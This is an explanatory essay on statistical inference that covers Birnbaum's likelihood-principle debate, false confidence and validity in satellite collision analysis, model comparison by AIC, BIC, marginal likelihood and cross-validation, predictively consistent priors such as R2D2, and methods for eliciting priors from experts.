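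Peña and Berger reply that Birnbaum had already assumed the "missing" hypothesis, because he stated the principles as equalities between values of $\mathrm{Ev}$, and equality is transitive. They also point out that sufficiency is not redundant if conditionality covers only 50–50 mixtures, as in the proof above. They agree with Evans, though, that the table is a real problem for frequentists, since nobody has found a general rule for choosing which ancillary to condition on.

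Peña and Berger seem to be right about the logic, because Birnbaum wrote of equal evidence, and sharing a factor is different from being equal. Evans's example is better read as a reason to doubt the premise. A frequentist who thinks the reliability of an estimate is part of the evidence should deny that conditioning on an ancillary always leaves the evidence unchanged.

Mayo finds a different fault. She reads conditionality partly as an instruction to use the error rates of the experiment that took place, once the analyst knows which it was, and to ignore the mixture. For the coin, sufficiency makes the two results equivalent when the analyst averages over the plans and reports 0.053 for both. Under conditionality, the analyst should then replace 0.053 with 0.073 or 0.033. On this reading, the equalities can't be chained together, because "the evidence in the mixture" means the averaged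 figure in step 2 and the unaveraged one in step 3.

Dawid objects that Birnbaum's principle only equates two bodies of evidence and does not favour either way of calculating them. Mayo answers in the rejoinder that Birnbaum's own wording includes "ignoring the over-all structure of the mixture experiment", so an analyst who averages over the mixture has already violated it. Peña and Berger say the disagreement arises because Mayo applies sufficiency to the output of a method, such as the averaged p-value, but applies conditionality to the conclusion a person finally draws. If both principles apply to the conclusion, the proof works, and the person who reports 0.073 in one case and 0.033 in the other violates sufficiency.

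Greg Gandenberger published a new proof in 2015 that, as Evans notes, avoids some of the earlier objections.

### What a computer can settle

Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, checked the mathematics in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. They used the AI model GPT-6 Astra to help write the proofs. The verified results include counterparts of all ten numbered results in Evans's paper, and apply to experiments with finitely many outcomes and parameter values. The third-tail plan isn't covered because the tosses could go on forever, but it would be if they were capped at a thousand, and the cap wouldn't change the likelihood of what happened.

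Their central theorem is that a procedure, meaning any rule that assigns a report to each combination of experiment and outcome, obeys the likelihood principle exactly when it gives equal reports wherever general conditionality requires them. The proof links any two results with proportional likelihoods by applying conditionality four times. It embeds each experiment in a larger one with two ancillaries. Conditioning on one ancillary gives back the original experiment, and conditioning on the other gives a yes-or-no experiment. For the coin, both plans lead to the same yes-or-no experiment, in which "yes" has probability $44\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$.

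Sufficiency alone does not imply the likelihood principle. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota prove that a p-value built from the likelihood ratio always satisfies sufficiency, but they give an example in which two results with proportional likelihoods get p-values of 0.1 and 0.2. Conditionality is therefore the premise that rules out such p-values.

The Lean proof shows that Birnbaum's argument is valid, but it cannot show that the argument is sound. It takes as given the definition of conditionality and a single function $\mathrm{Ev}$ that assigns evidence to every experiment. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota stress that once this function is in place, equalities between evidence values chain together automatically. Whether evidence really works like that depends on what scientists should mean by "evidence", which a proof checker cannot settle.

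The theorem also applies more narrowly than people often suppose. Evans (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, complains that some people cite it as a reason not to check models and priors. Both Evans and Mayo reject this, because the principles apply only once the analyst has accepted the model. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science*, give the example of a model in which the data come from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and unknown mean. A scattered sample that averages zero and a sample of all zeros have proportional likelihoods, so they support the same conclusions about the mean. But the sample of zeros looks nothing like draws from a bell curve, and an analyst can't detect this from the likelihood alone.

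### False confidence

Error control also conflicts with the use of probability to express what the data support. Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson proved a theorem to this effect in 2019, in a paper about satellite collisions. Let $Q_x(H)$ be the probability that some method gives to a claim $H$ after data $x$. The method may be Bayesian or not, provided that it spreads its probability continuously over the parameter values. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, defines the *false confidence rate* as the highest frequency with which the method gives $H$ a probability above $1 - \alpha$ when $H$ is false:

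$$\sup_{\theta \notin H} P_\theta\{Q_X(H) > 1 - \alpha\}.$$

According to the theorem, for any $\alpha$ above 0 and any frequency below 1, some claim has a false confidence rate above that frequency. For example, some claim will get a probability above 99% more than 95% of the time in a situation where it is false.

Satellites show how this could matter. In a simplified case, two satellites will collide if they pass within 20 metres of each other, and the tracking error has a standard deviation of 200 metres in each of the two relevant directions. An analyst uses a flat prior for their true separation at closest approach. The most alarming measurement possible is a separation of zero, and even then the posterior probability of a collision is only

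$$1 - e^{-20^2/(2 \times 200^2)} \approx 0.005.$$

If the satellites are heading straight for each other, the analyst will therefore always be at least 99.5% sure that they will miss. With a tracking error of 1,000 metres, the analyst would be at least 99.98% sure, so worse data make the analyst more confident that the satellites are safe.

Martin rejects the possible objection that "they will miss" is an easy claim to be confident about because it covers nearly all possible separations. Large claims can be false and small ones true, he argues, so size should not affect reliability. He also simulates a regression with 25 observations, where the claim is that the true regression line crosses zero to the right of −1. The claim is false, since the true crossing point is −3, but the posterior tends to give it a relatively high probability. Martin conjectures that the problem arises with non-linear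 functions of the parameters, such as this crossing point, which is a ratio. The distance between two satellites is also non-linear in their positions.

A Bayesian can reply that a collision probability of 0.5% does not mean the satellite is safe. If a collision would be more than 200 times as bad as a small change of course, the operator should change course. If the prior reflects how often satellites really come close, about one in 200 of the cases with a computed probability of 0.5% will end in a collision. The theorem concerns the worst case, while a Bayesian's probabilities are meant to be right on average over the prior. This is a good answer when there is a genuine prior, but Martin is concerned with cases where there isn't one, and a flat prior does not supply it.

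Evans has a further reply, because he judges evidence by how the data change a probability rather than by its final size. Suppose the prior for the separation is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2,000 metres in each direction. The prior probability of a collision is then about 0.005%, and a measured separation of zero raises it a hundredfold, to 0.5%. If the satellites are heading straight for each other, about 99% of possible measurements would raise the probability of a collision and so count as evidence for one.

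Martin's own remedy is to stop using ordinary probabilities for this purpose. He requires *validity*: the chance of giving a false claim more than $1 - \alpha$ support should be at most $\alpha$, for every claim and every $\alpha$. To achieve it, he gives each claim a lower and an upper probability. The method first scores each parameter value by asking how often data generated under that value would fit it as badly as the observed data do,

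$$\pi_x(\theta) = P_\theta\{R(X, \theta) \le R(x, \theta)\},$$

where $R$ is the likelihood at $\theta$ divided by its maximum. The upper probability of a claim is the highest score among the values that make it true. The lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability of the claim's negation, and this is the number that must seldom be high for a false claim.

When the measured separation between the satellites is 100 metres, the lower probability of collision is 0 and the upper is 0.92, whereas the flat-prior posterior gives 0.004. The wide range fairly reflects how little the tracking data show, but it is little help to an operator who has to decide what to do. Martin notes that validity alone is easy to achieve, since a method that always answered "between 0 and 1" would be valid.

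Requiring validity also makes the result depend on the stopping rule again. For the 9 heads and 3 tails, the upper probability that the coin is fair is 0.146 if the plan was to toss 12 times and 0.158 if the plan was to stop at the third tail. The difference is small, but a method that obeys the likelihood principle would give the same value under both plans.

### Error rates for design, conditioning for inference

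Evans addresses the conflict by applying the competing demands at different stages. The analyst uses error rates to design the study, then conditions on the observed data and ignores results that did not occur.

This settles the case of the 12 tosses. Suppose again that the coin is either fair or a trick coin. Before anyone tosses it, the two plans have different merits:

| Chance of misleading evidence | 12-toss plan | Third-tail plan |
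|---|---|---|
| For a trick coin, when the coin is fair | 19% | 14% |
| For a fair coin, when it is a trick coin | 16% | 32% |

Someone who is particularly concerned about missing a trick coin should choose the 12-toss plan. Once 9 heads and 3 tails have appeared, the plan no longer affects the evidence. A Bayesian also avoids the puzzle of the two ancillaries, because conditioning on all the data removes the need to choose between them.

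The split allows for problems in which only long-run error rates matter. Peña and Berger describe a factory that repeatedly tests its production line, using whichever of two gauges happens to be free. For a fixed overall rate of false alarms, the factory will catch more faults by letting the rate differ between the gauges than by holding each gauge to 5%. Following the conditionality principle would cost the factory money, but the factory wants a good policy and doesn't need to weigh the evidence from any one test.

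The researcher who samples until the result looks significant is harder to deal with, because how well conditioning protects against being misled depends on the prior. With a flat prior, the 95% posterior interval excludes zero every time this researcher stops, even if the true mean is zero. If the analyst instead gives some prior probability to a mean of exactly zero and spreads the rest over a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as a single observation, stopping at observation 169 gives a Bayes factor of about 1.9 in favour of zero, even though the result looks significant. Evans would rule out the flat prior because it is improper, but a very wide proper prior without the extra probability on zero would behave in almost the same way.

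The division of labour also fails to satisfy Mayo and, in his later work, Birnbaum, who hold that the chance of being misled is part of what the evidence means. Their objection is strongest when the analyst can no longer change the design. An analyst who receives a finished data set can still calculate how likely the original plan was to mislead and report that figure with the conclusion. But Evans's measure of evidence does not depend on that figure, so readers must decide for themselves how much it should lower their trust in the result.

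## How should a model be chosen?

Choosing a model involves proposing candidates, using what is known about how the data arose, and then comparing them. Neither Birnbaum's principles nor Evans's division of labour between design and inference helps to find a model. Statisticians have written a great deal about comparing models but, as Al-Labadi and colleagues note, very little about proposing them.

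### Proposing candidates

Fisher called the choice of a model the problem of specification, and in 1922 he wrote that it was "entirely a matter for the practical statistician". He advised using mathematical forms one knows how to handle, and more elaborate forms when there are more data. In 1925 he added that the choice is not arbitrary, because it requires understanding how the data originated. *Where do statistical models come from?* (Spanos, 2006) traces what happened to the problem after 1922.

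Jerzy Neyman distinguished two kinds of model. An *interpolatory formula* is a convenient, flexible family of curves from which the analyst picks the one that fits best. An *explanatory model* describes the mechanism behind the data, and Neyman's favourite example was Mendel's account of inheritance. The logistic curve for the toxin is an interpolatory formula, whereas an explanatory model would start from how an animal's body absorbs and clears it.

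Erich Lehmann, a student of Neyman's, reviewed this work in *Model Specification* (1990). He held that explanatory models need detailed knowledge of the subject, which statisticians cannot supply in general, so a general theory of modelling seemed out of reach. Statistics could still offer a "reservoir" of models with well-understood properties and some methods for choosing among them. But Lehmann noticed that those methods apply only after someone has chosen the general type of model. A procedure for choosing the predictors in a regression, for example, assumes that the model should be a regression.

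Spanos thinks analysts can make more progress by keeping statistical and scientific knowledge apart at first. The analyst begins with a statistical model that describes the regularities in the data without reference to theory, and tests its assumptions. The analyst then adds the theory as a set of restrictions on this model, and can reject them if they don't fit the data. For the toxin, the statistical model could give each of the four groups its own death rate, and the logistic curve would be a restriction that replaces the four free rates with two free numbers.

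This is a good way to expose a theory to the data, but somebody still has to think of the logistic curve. The model with four rates is also hard to test, because it fits any four death counts perfectly. David Cox (2007), in *Applied Statistics*, warns that a model with so many parameters leaves no information for criticising it.

Cox also says that in parts of physics with a strong theory, it would be foolish to use a model that contradicts the theory. In other fields, people hold firm traditional views that the evidence doesn't support, and there he thinks the data should take precedence. In any field, he recommends that each research question have a parameter that addresses it and means something in the subject, such as a rate of change. This parameter should also keep most of its meaning if the model turns out to be slightly wrong.

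In practice, analysts alternate between proposing models and comparing them. *Bayesian Workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2026) describes modelling as a cycle of building a model, checking it and improving it, although revising a model in light of the data can distort the inferences that follow.

### What a parameter means in a false model

In their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith called a problem *M-closed* if the analyst assumes that one of the candidate models is true, and *M-open* if the analyst does not. In the M-closed case, it makes sense to ask how probable each model is. In the M-open case, the analyst already believes that every candidate is false, so a posterior probability of 0.9 for one of them cannot mean 90% confidence that it is true.

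A false model has no true parameter value either. The usual substitute is the value that brings the model closest to the true distribution $p$, where the measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, f_\theta) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{f_\theta(x)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a model from the truth is the average amount by which the log-probability of the data under the truth exceeds their log-probability under the model. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. When the model is true, the parameter value that minimizes the divergence is the true value.

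Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and secretly swaps it for another halfway through. The first coin has a heads probability of 0.5 and the second has 0.7. An analyst who assumes a single constant $\theta$ has a false model, and the closest value of $\theta$ is 0.6. This value is still useful as the average chance of heads over the whole series, although no toss had that chance.

In the toxicity model, the substitute can be less meaningful. Suppose a toxin's true death rates at log-doses of 0, 1 and 2 are 10%, 50% and 60%, which do not lie on a logistic curve. The closest logistic curve has a slope of 2.2 in an experiment that uses only the lower two doses, and 0.4 in one that uses only the upper two. Two laboratories with very large samples could therefore correctly report quite different slopes for the same toxin. They would still agree that more toxin kills more animals, so by Cox's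 standard it is safer here to ask about the sign of the slope than about its size.

### Four ways to compare candidates

The best-known criteria start from the likelihood at its highest point. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameter value that fits the data best, $k$ the number of free parameters and $n$ the number of observations. The *Akaike information criterion* (AIC), which Hirotugu Akaike introduced in 1973, is

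$$\mathrm{AIC} = -2 \log f_{\hat\theta}(x) + 2k,$$

and lower values are better. AIC addresses the question of which fitted model would, on average, give the highest probability to new data from the same source. The penalty corrects for the fact that the best-fitting value partly fits noise. In a large sample from a model that is at least nearly true, each free parameter raises the log-likelihood by about half a unit in this way. It also costs about half a unit on new data, where the noise is different. The gap is therefore about one unit per parameter, and doubling it gives $2k$.

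The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, has a penalty that grows with the amount of data:

$$\mathrm{BIC} = -2 \log f_{\hat\theta}(x) + k \log n.$$

For large samples, BIC is roughly $-2$ times the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. It is used to estimate which model is most probable, assuming that one of them is true and all were equally probable before the data were seen.

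An analyst with a prior for each model's parameters can answer the same question without the approximation, by comparing the marginal likelihoods themselves.

*Leave-one-out cross-validation* removes one observation, fits the model to the rest and records the log-probability that the fitted model gives to the missing observation. Repeating this for every observation and adding up the results gives

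$$\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(x_i \mid x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ stands for all the data except $x_i$. The question is how well the model predicts one more observation after learning from almost all the others.

### Sixty heads in a hundred tosses

The four criteria can select different models even for a coin. Suppose 100 tosses give 60 heads. One candidate model is a fair coin, which has no free parameters. The other is a coin with an unknown chance of heads, with a uniform prior for the criteria that require one. The next table multiplies the two log-probabilities by $-2$ to put all four criteria on the same scale, where lower is better.

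| Method | Fair coin | Unknown bias | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 138.6 | 136.6 | Unknown bias, by 2.0 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 138.6 | 136.6 | Unknown bias, by 2.0 |
| Marginal likelihood | 138.6 | 138.8 | Fair coin, by 0.2 (a Bayes factor of 1.1) |
| BIC | 138.6 | 139.2 | Fair coin, by 0.6 |

The best-fitting chance of heads, 0.6, makes these tosses about 7.5 times as probable as a fair coin does, a gain of 4.0 on this scale. The methods differ in how much they deduct for choosing 0.6 after seeing the data. AIC and cross-validation deduct about 2.0, the marginal likelihood 4.2 and BIC 4.6.

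Cross-validation and the marginal likelihood disagree here, despite using the same model and prior, because they score different predictions. One can calculate the marginal likelihood by predicting the tosses in order, each from the ones before it. With a uniform prior, the model gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss. If that toss is heads, it gives heads 2/3 on the second, and its predictions settle near 0.6 only after dozens of tosses. The marginal likelihood includes the poor early predictions. Cross-validation leaves them out because it predicts every toss from the other 99.

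Which of these to use depends on what the analyst wants to know. An analyst who wants to predict the next toss can ignore the early mistakes, because there are already 100 tosses to learn from. One who wants to know whether the coin is fair should count them, because 60 heads is weaker evidence for a hypothesis that could have accommodated almost any number of heads.

None of these preferences is strong. A Bayes factor of 1.1 raises the probability of a fair coin from 50% to just 52%. The Bayes factor also depends on the prior. An analyst who thought that any bias must lie between 0.4 and 0.6 would get one of about 2.3 against the fair coin.

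The methods often agree when the data are clearer. For the 20 animals, one can compare a constant death rate, the logistic curve, a similar S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution, and a separate death rate for each group.

| Model | Free parameters | Best-fit probability of the death counts | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant death rate | 1 | 0.00005 | 21.7 | 22.7 |
| Logistic curve | 2 | 0.138 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
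| Normal curve | 2 | 0.141 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Four separate rates | 4 | 0.142 | 11.9 | 15.9 |

The constant rate loses by a wide margin on both criteria, and four separate rates improve the fit too little to justify the extra parameters. The two S-shaped curves differ by less than 0.1, which is too little to choose between them, so an analyst who prefers the logistic curve needs a reason other than these data.

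### Finding the true model and predicting well

A true model can predict worse than a false one. If a coin's chance of heads is 0.51, the fair-coin model is false and the model with unknown bias is true. Yet using 0.5 gives an error of only 0.01, while estimating the chance from 100 tosses typically gives an error of about 0.05. Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026) found the same in *To select or not to select*, which simulated regressions with 100 observations. When a predictor had a real but very weak effect, the model that wrongly left it out predicted better than the model that included it.

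This is why AIC and BIC have different strengths. If a coin is exactly fair, AIC chooses the unknown-bias model about 16% of the time in long series, and further tosses don't reduce this figure. BIC makes the same mistake about 3.5% of the time with 100 tosses and 0.2% of the time with 10,000. BIC has a property called *consistency*, which means that when one of the candidates is true, its chance of selecting the simplest true one approaches 100% as the data accumulate, under fairly general conditions.

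The penalty that makes BIC consistent can also make its estimates less accurate when a coin is slightly biased. BIC chooses the unknown-bias model only if the share of heads is at least about 2.1 standard errors from one half with 100 tosses, or about 3.0 with 10,000. If a coin's bias is just below the threshold, BIC will often choose the fair-coin model, and the analyst will then report a 0.5 chance of heads when the observed share would have been more accurate.

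This loss of accuracy can be measured by the average squared error in the reported chance of heads. The next table gives the ratio of this error to that of an analyst who always reports the observed share, for the coin on which the criterion does worst. The ratios are calculated with a normal approximation.

| Tosses | Worst case with AIC | Worst case with BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 5.2 |
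| 1,000,000 | 1.7 | 7.7 |

AIC's worst case stays the same, while BIC's keeps getting worse relative to the simple alternative.

Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that no criterion has both strengths in regression, where the aim is to estimate how an outcome depends on some predictors. If a criterion is consistent, its worst-case error must shrink more slowly than the best achievable rate as the data grow, even when the true model is among the candidates. Averaging the models according to their posterior probabilities, instead of choosing one, does not avoid the problem.

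Yang's theorem concerns the worst case, and the worst coin for BIC changes with the number of tosses. For any one coin with a fixed bias, BIC eventually detects the bias and does as well as AIC. But the analyst doesn't know which coin they have, so they must decide whether it would be worse to miss the true model or to estimate badly.

### Why the winner looks too good

Cross-validation gives a nearly unbiased estimate of how well a single model predicts, but the best score among many models tends to overstate how well that model predicts. Suppose twenty people each claim to have a rule for predicting a fair coin. None of the rules works, so each would be expected to get about 50 out of 100 tosses right, but the best of the twenty will get about 59 right on average. On new tosses, that rule will be right only about half the time.

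Each model's score is its real performance plus some luck. The model with the highest score tends to have been lucky as well as good, so its score tends to overstate its real performance. This bias is worse with more candidates, less data, or candidates of nearly equal quality.

*Forward selection* is particularly vulnerable to overfitting. It starts with no predictors and repeatedly adds whichever one improves the score most. With 50 possible predictors, it tries 50 models at the first step, 49 at the second and so on, for a total of 1,275. Riha and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this kind of search led to overfitted models, which fit the existing data better but predict new data worse. Data not used in the search would give an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's performance, but would not correct a bad choice.

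### Can a better prior replace selection?

Analysts often choose a small model because they fear that a large one will overfit. Riha and colleagues argue that the prior is often to blame and that choosing a smaller model merely compensates for it. They start from what a prior implies about the data as predictors are added.

In a linear regression, the *signal* is the part of the outcome that comes from the predictors, calculated by multiplying each predictor by its coefficient and adding the results. A common prior gives each coefficient an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the predictors are standardised, each adds 1 to the prior variance of the signal. If the noise also has a variance of 1, the signal accounts for about 5/6 (83%) of the outcome's variance with five predictors, and 30/31 (97%) with 30. With 30 predictors, the analyst has in effect claimed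 that they explain nearly all of the outcome's variance, though no single coefficient's prior looks unreasonable.

Riha and colleagues call a sequence of priors *predictively consistent* if it avoids this. Let $\eta_d$ be the signal in a model with $d$ components, such as predictors. The formal requirement is that there are finite numbers $C$ and $L$ such that

$$\mathrm{Var}(\eta_d) \le C \ \text{ for every } d, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\eta_d) \to L \ \text{ as } d \to \infty.$$

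The variance here is the one the prior implies before any data are seen. Independent normal priors fail because this variance equals $d$, so it grows without limit as $d$ increases.

They also define a weaker condition, *predictive parsimony*, which requires the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the signal distributions of successive models to have a finite sum. Independent normal priors satisfy it, because a new predictor changes the signal distribution less when the model already has many. But the total variance still grows without limit as predictors are added, so predictive parsimony alone is not enough.

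Their main example of a consistent prior is the *R2D2 prior*, which other statisticians had developed earlier. The analyst first puts a prior on $R^2$, the proportion of the variance in the outcome that the predictors explain. Riha and colleagues use one with a mean of 1/3. The R2D2 prior then divides the corresponding variance among the coefficients in random shares that add up to one. When the analyst adds a predictor, the others get smaller shares and the prior on $R^2$ stays the same.

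The experiments compare models by the log-probability they give to 2,000 new observations, rescaled to the size of the original sample. On this scale, a difference of 4 or less can mean that two models predict about equally well. The first comparison of priors used 100 observations from a regression with 30 correlated predictors that together explained half the variance. With independent normal priors, adding predictors made the predictions worse, even though the true model contained all 30. With the R2D2 prior, including all 30 did not make the predictions worse. The two priors performed similarly in some settings with 30 uncorrelated predictors. Repeating the experiment with yes-or-no outcomes and logistic regression gave much the same results.

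Another experiment used forward selection on 50 predictors. Only 15 had any effect, which should have favoured selection. With independent bell curves as priors, stopping early sometimes prevented worse predictions. But once the models had at least five predictors, those with the R2D2 prior always predicted better, and including all 50 did no harm. An analyst who wanted a short list of predictors could still get one by *projection*, which means choosing smaller models to approximate the full model's predictions. These smaller models could also predict very well.

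Polynomials failed most dramatically. Riha and colleagues generated 50 observations from a curve and fitted polynomials of up to degree 19, with predictor values between −3 and 3. At a value of 3, the degree-19 term multiplies its coefficient by $3^{19}$, more than a billion, so even a prior on that coefficient that seems modest allows absurdly large predictions. The high-degree polynomials predicted badly, but Gaussian processes and penalised splines, which are flexible curves whose priors discourage extreme wiggles, stayed accurate as they became more complex.

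Riha and colleagues conclude that when a simpler model predicts better, the analyst should reconsider the larger model's prior. Their results support this as worth trying, but the prior they compared against was a weak competitor. They did not test a bell-curve prior that narrows as predictors are added, which would also keep the variance under control. They expect such a prior to shrink all coefficients strongly towards zero, including the large ones. The experiments also covered only models that add up separate components, with at least as many observations as predictors.

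A stable prior can be harmful if it treats different kinds of quantities the same way. Riha and colleagues simulated a randomised trial of a treatment, with 150 people and 100 background variables. The treatment and background variables together explained 20% of the variance in the outcome, and the treatment contributed a fifth of that. The next table shows how well four models estimated the treatment effect over 500 repetitions. Their intervals should have contained the true effect 90% of the time.

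| Model and prior | Intervals containing the true effect | Average interval length | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment only | 92% | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| All variables, independent bell curves | 87% | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| All variables, one R2D2 prior for everything | 12% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| All variables, R2D2 for the background and a separate prior for the treatment | 90% | 0.87 | 0.27 |

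The single R2D2 prior assumed the treatment was no more likely to matter than any of the other 100 variables, and it shrank the treatment's estimated effect to roughly a sixth of its size or less. The intervals were short and nearly always missed the true effect. Giving the treatment its own prior solved the problem, but compared with the simplest model, the intervals were only slightly shorter and the typical error was the same.

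### When the question is which model is true

A scientist may want to know which of the 50 predictors matter, and a model that predicts well with all of them does not show which ones do. The R2D2 prior gives each coefficient a continuous distribution, so the probability that a coefficient is exactly zero is zero both before and after seeing the data. The scientist can still ask whether an effect is too small to matter, which is often a better question because few real effects are exactly zero.

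Some rival theories differ on a specific claim, such as whether a particle exists. If one of the theories may well be true, the marginal likelihood, or BIC as an approximation to it, is a better way to choose between them than AIC or cross-validation. The scientist then has to defend the priors as well as the models, because a poor prior can make the marginal likelihood favor a false theory over a true one.

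All four methods also only compare models with each other. For the earlier coin with a heads probability of 0.9, each would have ranked 3/4 above 1/2 without showing that both were false. The scientist therefore needs to check the winning model against the data separately.

Cox notes that the literature on choosing models by AIC, BIC and similar criteria is mostly about prediction, and he gives different advice to people who want to interpret a model. They should usually report all the models that fit about equally well, and they should not drop a variable the study set out to investigate just because its effect was not statistically significant. Cox also distinguishes simplicity from having few parameters. A simple answer to the research question is desirable, but getting a secure one may require a complicated model.

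Sometimes two theories imply exactly the same distribution for the data. Neyman drew attention to this after George Pólya found that two radically different mechanisms could produce identical distributions. For example, Pólya's urn starts with one white ball and one black ball, and each ball drawn is returned along with another of the same colour, so drawing white makes white more likely next time. Another mechanism is a coin whose chance of heads is picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 before the first toss. The tosses do not affect each other, yet every sequence of heads and tails has the same probability as the corresponding sequence of white and black balls.

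No criterion can choose between the urn and the coin from the sequence alone, however long it is. The scientist would have to intervene, for example by adding ten black balls to the urn partway through and seeing whether white becomes rarer.

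## How is expert knowledge turned into a prior?

A prior can imply things its author never intended. In the regressions of Riha and colleagues, modest-looking priors on 30 coefficients together implied that the predictors explained nearly all of the variation in the outcome. A careless prior can go just as wrong in the toxicity experiment, which has only two coefficients. This is one reason Evans and his co-authors want priors to come from elicitation.

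### The trouble with a vague prior

An analyst who knows little about the toxin might give the intercept and slope independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 20, hoping that such wide priors will leave everything to the data. In the logistic model, $\beta_1 + \beta_2 x$ is the log-odds of death, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. At a log-dose of 1 this is just $\beta_1 + \beta_2$, and its prior standard deviation is $\sqrt{20^2 + 20^2} \approx 28.3$. The probability of death is below 0.01 or above 0.99 whenever the log-odds are more than 4.595 from zero. With $Z$ for a standard normal variable, the prior probability of this is

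$$P\left(|Z| > \frac{4.595}{28.3}\right) \approx 0.87.$$

The analyst has therefore claimed, with 87% confidence, that this dose kills either almost every animal or almost none. The prior gives only about a 6% chance of a death rate between 10% and 90%. A larger standard deviation makes the prior more extreme because, as Al-Labadi and colleagues point out, all the prior probability then concentrates at 0 and 1.

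The S-shaped curve causes the problem. Raising the log-odds from 10 to 20 increases the probability of death by less than 0.00005. Most of the values that a wide prior covers therefore mean almost certain death or almost certain survival.

For someone who knows nothing about a death rate, a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 is a more natural choice. A normal prior on the log-odds with a standard deviation of 1.702 closely approximates it. But no single prior expresses ignorance about the whole curve, because the prior on the slope depends on the doses at which the analyst assumes ignorance of the death rate. Independent priors of this kind at log-doses of −0.5 and 0.5 give the slope a standard deviation of 2.4, while the same priors at −1 and 1 give it 1.2.

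### A prior for the toxin

A pharmacologist is more likely to have an opinion about death rates than about regression coefficients. In the 1990s, Edward Bedrick, Ronald Christensen and Wesley Johnson therefore proposed putting priors on the probability of the outcome at a few chosen predictor values. Al-Labadi and colleagues adapt this idea to produce a normal prior on the coefficients.

The expert considers as many doses as there are coefficients, here log-doses of −0.5 and 0.5, and gives a lower and an upper bound for the death rate at each. The expert should be virtually certain of these bounds, which Al-Labadi and colleagues take to mean 99% sure that both hold. The analyst converts the bounds to log-odds and centres a normal distribution on the log-odds of their midpoint.

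| Log-dose | Bounds on death rate | Midpoint | Bounds in log-odds | Prior mean | Prior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.15 to 0.75 | 0.45 | −1.73 to 1.10 | −0.20 | 0.490 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.95 | 0.60 | −1.10 to 2.94 | 0.41 | 0.580 |

The standard deviations come from the 99%. If the expert's beliefs about the two doses are independent, each pair of bounds must hold with probability $\sqrt{0.99} \approx 0.995$. For the lower dose, the analyst looks for the largest $\sigma$ that satisfies

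$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.10 + 0.20}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{-1.73 + 0.20}{\sigma}\right) \ge 0.995,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. A computer finds 0.490 by trial and error. A smaller value would also satisfy the condition, but it would claim more knowledge than the expert expressed.

Call the log-odds at the two doses $a$ and $b$. Since the doses are one unit apart and symmetric around zero, the coefficients are

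$$\beta_1 = \frac{a + b}{2}, \qquad \beta_2 = b - a.$$

The intercept therefore has a prior mean of 0.105 and a variance of 0.144, and the slope has a mean of 0.610 and a variance of 0.577. Their covariance is 0.048.

Al-Labadi and colleagues admit that they are not experts in bioassay (measuring a substance's strength by its effect on living things), and they invented the expert whose beliefs their prior represents. A real expert might object to this prior because it gives a 21% probability to a negative slope, which would mean that more toxin kills fewer animals. The method allows this by treating beliefs about the two doses as independent, but an expert who learned that the lower dose killed 70% of animals would surely expect the higher dose to kill at least as many. Al-Labadi and colleagues suggest making independence more plausible by choosing doses whose predictor vectors are at right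 angles, but that would have required log-doses such as −1 and 1. The prior also concentrates on gentle slopes. A slope of 8 fits the observed deaths well but is nearly ten standard deviations above the prior mean, so it is important to test this prior against the data. Readers can trace these problems to particular choices because Al-Labadi and colleagues published each step.

### Questions an expert can answer

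Analysts often question an expert by asking for *quantiles*, the values below which the unknown quantity lies with given probabilities. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) describes free software for building and documenting priors, and gives the example of an expert on a cancer drug. The expert sees a 25% chance that fewer than 20% of patients respond, a 60% chance that fewer than 35% do, and an 80% chance that fewer than 50% do. The analyst then looks for a distribution that comes close to these answers. Beta distributions are a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1, and the one with parameters 2 and 4 gives 26%, 57% and 81%. When combined with trial data, this prior carries as much weight as data from six patients.

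A distribution with two parameters usually can't match three answers exactly, so the third answer is a check. If the fit is bad, the expert may have been inconsistent, or the analyst may need another family of distributions. In the *roulette method*, the expert instead places chips in the bins of a histogram, and the share of chips in each bin is the probability the expert gives it.

These methods can fail if the expert has no real opinion to report. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of the field, warns that most people can't put their knowledge into probabilities. They will still give numbers when asked, perhaps after very little thought. The review also describes an approach that treats the expert's answers as noisy data about their beliefs, so the analyst infers the prior from the answers instead of using them directly.

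Another response is to ask experts about data they might see. A pharmacologist could say how many of 100 animals would die at a given dose, and a computer could search for coefficient priors that predict similar numbers. In a related method, the expert repeatedly picks the most plausible of several simulated histograms.

*PriorWeaver* (Xiao, Oulasvirta and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having people invent a whole data set. Someone who wants to relate exam scores to study hours and attendance adds imaginary students to linked charts until the charts look right. The software then draws 100 samples of 50 students each from the invented data, fits the regression to every sample, and uses the spread of the estimates as the prior. It also shows the exam scores this prior predicts, and the user can correct the invented data if, say, many scores are above 100.

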